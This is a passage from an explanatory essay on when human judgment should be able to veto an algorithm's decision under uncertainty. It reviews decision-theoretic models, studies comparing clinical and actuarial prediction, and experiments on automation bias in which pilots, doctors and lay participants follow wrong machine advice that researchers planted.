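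The arithmetic works, but the 0.05 and the 300 are not based on measurement. Steele and Stefánsson mostly reason in the other direction, inferring from the policy-maker's refusal how bad she expects the unlisted outcomes to be. This makes her caution consistent with expected utility but doesn't show that it is warranted. She may have some grounds for it, since new technologies have often had effects that nobody listed, but past surprises are only a rough guide to the size of the next one.

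The council also cannot protect itself by being pessimistic about the flood. Caution meant building the wall until the table had the extra column, but now building is the option that might do unforeseen harm. Widening the flood's probability range to run from 0 to 1 would not help either, because a table with columns only for "flood" and "no flood" still leaves out the chance that the builders will crack the foundations.

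## Arguments over what human judgment adds

Decision theory leaves the set of probabilities, the rule and the degree of caution partly open, and many people conclude that a human being should settle them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A recommendation needs probabilities, values and a list of options.
2. Under deep uncertainty, the data do not fix these.
3. Something other than the data must therefore fix them.
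4. That something should be human judgment.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, treats a prediction as one of three inputs to a decision, along with a set of possible actions and a judgment about payoffs. A recommendation needs all three almost by definition. Some recommendations do without probabilities, as when an engineer in the dam example advises the council to build because the worst flood would be ruinous. But the engineer has still chosen a rule that ignores probabilities, and data about floods did not determine that choice.

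The data leave these inputs open less often than people assume. As the dam example showed, the decision stays open only if the range of probabilities straddles the threshold, people disagree enough about values to move the threshold, or the list of possibilities may be missing something important. Anyone who defends human judgment in a particular case has to show that at least one of these conditions holds.

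If the data don't fix the inputs to a decision, something else must, and developers often settle it long before the decision, not necessarily with that decision in mind. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), an economic analysis of machine learning, describes how they do this through the loss function, which sets how heavily each kind of error counts in training, and through post-processing, such as setting the threshold at which a probability becomes a recommendation to treat. If developers count a missed tumour as 20 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the system should recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If they count the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

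Even a fully automatic system contains its developers' judgment, so defenders of the veto must mean something narrower, namely that the person facing the case should settle what the data leave open. This may be a claim about competence, that this person will do it better than the alternatives, or a claim about authority, that this person is entitled to do it even if they do it badly. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay on business strategy, similarly distinguishes the thinking tasks an AI can perform from the discretion an organisation grants it. A firm can refuse to delegate to a capable system or choose to delegate to an incapable one.

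### Prediction by machine, payoffs by people

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives the best-known economic account of what human judgment adds. In its model, a machine predicts the state of the world, and "judgment" means working out how good or bad each action would be in that state. For example, when a bank decides whether to approve a card payment, a machine can estimate the chance of fraud, but somebody has to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with approving a fraudulent payment.

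The model has a safe action, which yields the same payoff in every state, and a risky one, whose payoff the person does not know until they have thought about it. Suppose the safe action yields 6. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or 0. Someone with neither prediction nor judgment chooses the safe action, because the risky one yields 5 on average.

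A perfect prediction adds nothing by itself, because the person knows which state is coming but still doesn't know whether the risky action yields 10 or 0 in it. Judgment alone, if it takes no effort, raises the average from 6 to 7, because a quarter of the time the person discovers that the risky action is better in both states. With both judgment and a prediction, the average is 8, so judgment adds 1 without a prediction and 2 with one.

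Judgment usually takes time, which the model includes. If each day of thought has an even chance of settling the matter and each day's delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, the 8 is worth about 7.3. If a day's thought has only a one-in-five chance of success, the 8 is worth about 5.7, and the person should take the safe 6 without stopping to think. Even a perfect forecast does not help an official who cannot work out what she thinks of the outcomes before her deadline.

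Better prediction does not always make judgment more valuable. Someone who can easily think through every possible state gains less from a prediction of which one will occur, so for them prediction and judgment are partly substitutes. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same three economists add that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved those decisions.

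The model assumes that the decision-maker knows the probability of each state, that a safe option exists, and that only humans can determine payoffs. The first assumption excludes cases where the probabilities are incomplete. The second does not hold for the health official, because either closing the schools or keeping them open could go badly.

Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to many states, some of which the machine can't tell apart, and the result is awkward for the main argument. They suppose that thinking isn't worth the effort in those states, so the best choice there is the safe default, which a machine can apply. They conclude that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than people expect. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people already know what to do, and the most obscure, where nobody does, while humans keep the ones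 in between. On this account, machines would handle decisions under deep uncertainty. But the conclusion depends on there being a safe default, and where every option is dangerous, somebody has to decide which one will count as the default.

In *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, MacLeod (2025) applies the theory behind Bewley's status-quo rule to doctors and judges and concludes that human values are an essential input to the best choice. In the dam example, an attitude to risk could rank building and waiting when the set of probabilities did not. But MacLeod also says some AI tools need to incorporate human values explicitly. The values can therefore reach the decision through the tool, without a person weighing each case.

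### Whether a machine can learn the values

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans can determine payoffs because they saw no way for an AI to infer a person's utilities beyond rudimentary experiments. Developers now routinely train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the models can score new answers roughly as those people would. If a system learned in this way how an official trades weeks of schooling against hospital beds, the values would still have to come from people, as both economic models hold, but nothing in either model would require a person to be present when the decision is made. Agrawal and colleagues accept this, since they describe automation as judgment encoded in a machine.

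Learning values from choices is harder when the probabilities are incomplete. Suppose the council spends 30 million on the dam. It may think that a flood has a probability of 0.35 and would cost 100 million, or that it has a probability of 0.1 and would cost 400 million. Or it may accept the whole range from 0.1 to 0.6 and give the worst case half the weight. A system given only the decision can't tell which of these explains it. The system could ask the councillors about imaginary choices with stated odds, but they would still have to use their judgment, just at an earlier stage.

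There may also be no preference for an AI system to learn yet. Councillors who have never considered what the flooded cemetery is worth probably don't have a value in mind, and they will form a view when they have to. A system might predict that view accurately, but this would not amount to the councillors deciding, just as forecasting every vote in a town would not amount to holding the election. This objection applies even if the forecast is perfect, so it concerns who has the authority to decide rather than how well the system predicts.

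Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that the division into prediction and payoffs misdescribes professional work, where people weigh facts and values together. An algorithm must be given a goal, but whether a patient with a slight ache should take a drug, have physical therapy or learn to live with it depends on what counts as success. Written rules do not settle such disputes. American doctors have at least five sets of guidelines for congestive heart failure. In malpractice law, doctors who usually worked for the defence wrote guidelines that allowed a wide range of treatment, while those who worked for plaintiffs wrote strict ones.

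Programming a machine to follow any one of these guidelines would mean taking a side, but a doctor's own choice isn't necessarily better. Pasquale himself notes that American doctors routinely perform unnecessary procedures and that software may steer them away from some.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for human competence in the 1950s. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the equation's prediction, because everyone knows that people with a broken leg tend to stay at home. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data.

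The example shows that a person can use a fact without having any statistics about it, because they understand how it affects the outcome. The health official might learn such a fact. If the forecast assumed that all the wards were open, and she hears on Wednesday that a fire has closed half of them, she has good reason to discard the 80% whatever the transmission rate turns out to be.

Real broken legs are hard to tell from false ones. Suppose the equation gives a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 nights. On one of them the professor really has a broken leg, so overriding the equation gains one correct prediction. On nine others the sociologist mistakes something like a cold or a bad mood for a real exception and overrides the equation again. The equation would have been right on about eight of those nine nights and the sociologist is right on about one, a loss of about seven. Together,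 the ten overrides lower accuracy by about six percentage points. At these rates, overriding lowers accuracy if there are more than five false exceptions for every four real ones.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment," a 1989 article in *Science*, that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions to it, and that more of their corrections are wrong than right.

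Unlike the sociologist's equation, a language model can take the broken leg into account if it is in the case file. The person's advantage then depends on knowing something the machine has no access to, which field researchers have studied as private information.

### Experts against formulas

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, substantially worse in 6% to 16%, and about equally accurate in most of the others. The experts' experience made little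 difference.

The minority of studies that favoured the experts fits the broken-leg argument. In a 1996 review of the same literature, Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the experts having more information than the formula.

Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson conclude from evidence like this that data and algorithms alone usually beat even experienced experts. One of their examples is a six-variable model that predicted the US Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term better than 83 legal experts. Pasquale replies that experienced human experts supplied the data and built the algorithms. That is true, and it is a good reason to employ experts when building a system, but it is no reason to let them overrule the system's predictions afterwards.

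One reason formulas do well is that they give the same answer to the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%. Inconsistency matters because the average squared error of a set of estimates is

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

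A biased formula can be more accurate than unbiased human judgment if it is more consistent. Suppose an outbreak will need 100 beds. If officials' estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, their average squared error is 400. A crude formula that always gives 85 has a squared error of only 225. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed the benefit of consistency by fitting a formula to each of 29 clinicians' own judgments of psychiatric patients. The formula usually diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated.

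Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where similar cases recur and the outcomes become known. Fitting a formula requires such cases, so the evidence does not show whether formulas or people would do better in the third week of a new epidemic. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for defending expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people, too, develop reliable intuitions only in fairly regular environments where they can learn from feedback. An official facing her first outbreak of an unknown virus lacks both the regularity and the feedback.

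A ministry could measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer by giving ten officials the same outbreak file and comparing their forecasts. If the lowest forecast is 60 beds and the highest is 200, at least one of the two must be off by 70 beds or more. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the same test should apply to them. Disagreement about values is different, because two mayors who answer to different voters may legitimately make different choices from the same forecast.

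### Simple rules in unstable conditions

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can beat complex models when conditions are unstable and data are scarce. A complex model can fit many patterns, which lowers its bias, but its estimates vary more from one small sample to the next. A simple rule misses some patterns but varies less, so its total error can be lower. If the world also changes, the complex model may have learned details that no longer apply.

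Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009 and later overestimated several seasons. In *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence* (2022), Gigerenzer, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that it was less accurate than a simple rule that takes the latest reported figure as the forecast for this week.

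Gigerenzer's comparisons are strong evidence against assuming that a more complex system must be better in an outbreak. They give little support to human judgment, since a spreadsheet can also follow the simple rule of copying last week's figure, and would do so more consistently than an official who might be tempted to adjust it. A person might be good at choosing between the simple rule and the complex model, but the comparisons show only that simple rules can do better, not that officials know when they will.

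### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a bolder claim for human competence. They reject the idea that decisions under uncertainty depend mainly on prediction, and criticise Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb for holding it. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form causal theories about things that have not happened yet and then act to produce new data. They use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the evidence.

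Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence seemed to rule it out. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and inferred that a machine carrying a man could not fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, declared that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The German flight pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that developing a flying machine would take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about nine weeks later.

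In a 1900 letter, Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg argue that this belief led the Wright brothers to look for causes. The brothers watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at birds' weight. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They also built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that Lilienthal's figures overstated lift.

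The Wright brothers' story shows how useful a causal theory can be, but it is weak evidence about how human judgment compares with a machine's. LeConte and Kelvin were human experts using their judgment, and no machine made a forecast. Belief in flight also did not separate success from failure, since Lilienthal and Samuel Langley shared it. Langley's aircraft failed in front of a crowd shortly before the Wrights' flew. The brothers succeeded because of their experiments. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. An official who rejects good advice because of a private theory has the same difficulty.

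The Wrights could also test their designs in a wind tunnel, where failure did little harm, and they risked mainly their own lives. The official can't close the schools a hundred times to see what happens, but she can still use the method on a smaller scale. If she suspects that children rarely infect adults, she could have the families of infected pupils tested this week. That would give her a third option besides the "accept" and "refuse" on her screen.

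Felin and Holweg say that AI can't imitate human causal reasoning "at least presently". In another draft of their paper, they go further and write that a language model cannot generate new knowledge or solve new problems. Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, objects that instructions can give a model contrarian views. Claude 3 Sonnet answered no when asked whether a table is conscious, but treated the idea as a serious possibility when told to answer as a creative scientist. This example is weak because the speculation suggested no test. Hunter's stronger argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and a model that can learn which word comes next might also learn which action comes next.

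Results in mathematics have since refuted the unqualified claim. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write programs, scored the results automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. One program produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, 16 more than the largest set found before. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. AI systems have continued to produce new mathematics in 2026.

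In a similar case from laboratory science, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported in 2020 that a neural network trained on about 2,300 molecules had identified halicin, an antibiotic structurally unlike existing ones. Halicin treated bacterial infections in mice.

In these cases the systems produced new knowledge by proposing something that was then tested, which is close to what Felin and Holweg say people do. The premise that "machines only extrapolate from past data" is therefore too weak to support an argument for the human veto. But these results do not show that a machine would judge a decision to close the schools well, because that decision cannot be checked the way a computer can check a set of points in moments or a laboratory can check a molecule in weeks.

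### Machines that admit ignorance

People also argue that machines give overconfident answers where humans would recognise that they don't know enough. This overconfidence is often a fault of design. In *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, Gray (2024) describes a tool that gave a patient a 30.9% risk of sleep apnoea and labelled it low. If the tool reported a range, the doctor could take 29% to 33% as a sign of a stable result, but would know not to rely on a result of 5% to 95%. Gray also describes lending software that rejects applicants from minority groups because it has little data about them and no way to report uncertainty.

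A machine can represent a whole set of probabilities and apply maxmin expected utility, or any other cautious rule, consistently and without fatigue. This removes one supposed human advantage, though somebody still has to decide how cautious the rule should be.

When a machine signals that it cannot handle a situation, the person who takes over may also be unable to handle it. Gray gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. They were not used to flying by hand at that altitude, made a series of errors and stalled the aircraft. The autopilot could not have flown safely on false readings, but handing over control could help only if the pilots could fly the aircraft more safely.

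### What authority covers

According to the argument from authority, the people who bear the consequences have a claim to decide, themselves or through someone they can remove, how many weeks of schooling a hospital bed is worth and how much weight to give the worst case. That claim doesn't depend on how well the official forecasts. A vendor who sets these numbers without telling anyone has made a public decision without public authority, even if the numbers are sensible.

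But a legislature or a council could exercise the same authority in advance, by publishing the weights and having the machine apply them. This would be more consistent, and people could debate the weights before an emergency. The best reason to keep a person involved at the time is that nobody can list every case beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues compare programming to writing contracts. They cite the economist Jean Tirole's point that parties leave foreseeable events out of a contract because thinking of everything takes too much effort, and Herbert Simon's observation that employment contracts often allocate the right to decide because nobody can specify what an employee should do in every circumstance. An official's discretion can fill similar gaps when an outbreak forces a trade-off that the published weights don't cover.

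This authority covers judgments about values and risk, but it does not make a poor forecast good. In practice, these judgments are easy to confuse with forecasts, because an official who doubts the forecast can always say she is protecting schooling. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would still refuse if she fully accepted the forecast. If she would, she is weighing the outcomes, and her authority supports the refusal. Otherwise she is making a rival prediction, which should face the same scrutiny as the machine's.

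Only the broken-leg argument directly supports human prediction, and it applies to rare, decisive facts that the machine lacks. Felin and Holweg add a reason to let people propose theories and tests, but not to trust the theories before they are tested. The economists' models and Pasquale's objections support human authority over values and risk, exercised either in the case itself or in advance. Gigerenzer's evidence supports simpler rules, whether a person or a machine applies them. When the data do not settle a question, it does not follow that a person will predict the answer better, because the person lacks the missing data too.

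## Experiments in which people follow wrong advice

A human veto protects against a machine's mistakes only if the person notices them. Researchers test this by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong, usually when better evidence is available to them, and counting how often people follow it.

### The cockpit simulations

Psychologists did much of the early work on automation bias using flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students track a target while watching a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Half the students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told these students the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect. They planted 12 computer failures. Six times the computer gave no prompt when a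 gauge showed that action was needed, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted.

Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to prompt them about, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges in front of them showed the mistake. Students without the computer received no instructions, so they could not make such errors of commission.

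Airline pilots made mistakes similar to those of students, who have little training and nothing at stake. In a 1998 article on high-tech cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 experienced pilots in a more realistic simulator. The flight computer mishandled three routine changes, to altitude, heading and radio frequency, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The simulator also displayed an engine-fire warning with no other sign of a fire. Nearly all the pilots who saw the warning shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, so people's reports that they checked are poor evidence that they did.

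### Why people stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the most influential explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that errors of omission and commission both come largely from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks takes attention away from whichever seems to need it least. A machine that has worked well seems to need very little, and looking away from it seems safer the longer it runs without a problem.

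Parasuraman tested part of this idea in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Their participants did two manual tasks while an automated system looked for engine faults. People caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When they had nothing to do except watch for faults, they caught nearly all of them.

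Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias, because the bias also occurs when people have only one task, as Romeo and Conti note. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves describe people who looked up information that contradicted the machine's advice and still followed it. They suggest that these people looked at the information without taking it in, but this explanation relies on a very broad definition of attention.

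A rival explanation is that people wrongly believe the machine knows better. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to a failure to use the available information combined with a belief that the computer's judgment was superior. The two errors may therefore need different explanations. But people's stated opinion of a machine does not always predict what they do. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice as lower in quality if it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it.

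People may also accept advice to save effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who reviewed carbon emission figures. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from company reports, but the researchers controlled them. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The requirement made rejecting a suggestion more work, but it didn't make the mistakes harder to see. The health official in the outbreak example has a similar incentive if she can accept the forecast with a signature but must write a memo to refuse it.

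The last explanation is shared responsibility. People often work less hard in a group, and they may treat the computer as a colleague who is also keeping watch. This fits the experiment from 2000, in which students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. However, Romeo and Conti report that Kupfer and colleagues found no such benefit among people choosing job candidates with an AI dashboard. Emphasising their responsibility didn't make them check more, but warning them that the AI could be wrong did. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors in later cockpit experiments either.

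Attention explains missed events in monitoring tasks well, and Beck and colleagues' result is good evidence that effort matters too. Of the four explanations, shared responsibility has the weakest evidence.

### What the reviews counted

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt systematically reviewed 74 earlier studies in *Automation Bias* (2012). They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a person has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. Negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of cases in the medical studies that measured them. The reviewers also pooled a few studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who would be wrong in 30 cases out of 100 without the advice would be wrong in about 38 with it.

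These numbers are smaller than the cockpit rates, but the two have different denominators. The cockpit rates are shares of the occasions when the computer failed, while the 6% to 11% is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and a doctor abandons a right answer in 8 of those 20. Negative consultations then make up 8% of all cases, but 40% of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

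Romeo and Conti's newer review covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 experiments. Most of the 35 found some over-reliance, but the review included only studies focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so that proportion does not show how common the problem is.

In three of the studies, the researchers disputed that automation bias was at work. In one, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations about incidents such as burglaries and stabbings, and the officers tended to follow those that matched their own judgment. In another, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch.

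Romeo and Conti reply that these three studies can't explain cases such as Gaube's, where doctors followed advice that they had rated poorly. Both patterns probably occur. Selective acceptance is not very reassuring, though, because a person's veto is least useful when the advice reflects a prejudice the person shares.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a different review, raises the possibility that much of the effect comes from participants who don't care. It found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. The four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments and earn more by working fast.

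### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Some of the largest effects, however, come from experts doing a version of their own job. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

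| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bond and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in 30 doctors who interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Romeo and Conti report that wrong automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85% to 42%, and that of the other doctors from about 86% to 27%.

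Chatbots might worsen the problem, because their fluent prose can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases. Half were offered ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

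The doctors given error-free advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%. The 73% is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it scored only about 61% on the three with errors. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it shows that trained doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice but not how much the training helped.

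Planted errors may differ from those real systems make. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by using a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology specialists, mostly with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a common genetic test requires.

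With the AI, the specialists' estimates were on average closer to the truth. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 others, someone followed it from the wrong side to the right one. The test depended on which side of the threshold an estimate fell, so by that measure the switches towards the AI did slightly more harm than good.

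The 7% is close to Goddard's range and has the same kind of denominator, so it isn't the share of wrong advice that people accepted. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because some of the 38 specialists' switches might have happened without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, and no group in this experiment repeated the task without the AI.

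### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that chatbots have created "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They consider this deeper than ordinary automation bias and contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

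These experiments use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. One group worked alone. The other could consult a chatbot, not knowing that it gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

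People with access to a chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. After opening it, they followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They answered 71% correctly on questions where the chatbot was right and 32% on questions where it was wrong, while people working alone answered 46% correctly overall. Those with access were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

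The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without any help. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the questions. If access made a difference only when people opened the chatbot, which they did 53% of the time, there were about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 consultations. So most of the people who followed the wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues tried to remove this problem of initial agreement by recording people's own answers first, which Shaw and Nave did not do.

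In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. But they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they answered without it, getting 46% of questions right instead of 64%.

This result suggests that "surrender" is too strong a word, because people who had given up judging the answers would not have become twice as likely to reject the bad ones. It seems more likely that many participants expected the chatbot to be right and had too little evidence to change their minds until they received feedback.

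### A machine that gradually fails

In most of these experiments, the machine's reliability stays roughly the same. The health official's system, by contrast, worked on influenza and may not work on the new virus. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling her situation in a laboratory.

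The researchers asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of 10 recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. The participants received no feedback on their answers.

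Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. It also let the researchers measure how well people did without the AI.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The accuracy of their own first answers did not fall significantly. They could still tell normal hearts from abnormal ones by ear, but they often changed a correct classification after seeing the AI's answer.

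In the first block, people who could veto the AI did worse than the AI alone, at 81% compared with 90%. In the other three blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

Few participants realised that the AI was getting worse. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. After ten wrong answers in a row, trust in the AI had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0, the neutral point on a five-point scale.

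A rough calculation shows why the decline was hard to spot. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, they should disagree in about 27 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 24 of them, so deferring to it is sensible. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they should disagree in about 45 cases out of 100, only about two more in a block of ten.

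By the last block, this doctor would disagree with the AI in seven or eight cases out of ten. That would happen less than once in a hundred blocks if the AI were still 96% accurate, so anyone who kept a tally would have had strong evidence that the AI was faulty. Many participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led to this self-doubt.

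The researchers expected answering first to help. Over the whole experiment it made no difference, and in the last block the people who answered first did worse, with 52% correct against 65% for the others. This conflicts with several earlier results. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, likewise describes doctors who deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. The heart-sound result shows that answering first can fail to protect people when the machine performs worst, but with 24 people in each group, it is too weak to show that answering first does harm.

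The experiment has other limits. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures in the last block also make it hard to say what caused the low scores there, although people's unaided accuracy did not fall much. An AI that is wrong every time is an odd kind of failure, since anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. With patients unlike those it was trained on, a classifier's accuracy would more often fall towards chance, as in the third block.

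### Which conditions make it worse

Expertise has the most consistent effect. Experienced people followed wrong advice less often in the mammogram and electrocardiogram experiments, and more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection, but it is only partial. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Experience made radiologists less likely to accept a rating that was too high but gave little protection against one that was too low. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no measurable difference.

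The effort needed to check advice also matters in several studies. Besides Beck and colleagues' result, Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people trust a system more than they should when its output is hard to verify. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, the people who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Checking is extremely hard for an official who has only until Friday to assess a six-week forecast.

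Heavy workload reliably makes people miss failures in monitoring tasks, and several of the newer experiments in Romeo and Conti's review also link it to over-reliance. Workload makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it, since the radiologists followed wrong advice even though they had only one task.

Beck and colleagues surveyed their participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task, and these attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors and were more accurate overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. But scepticism does not always help, because overriding a very accurate system usually lowers accuracy.

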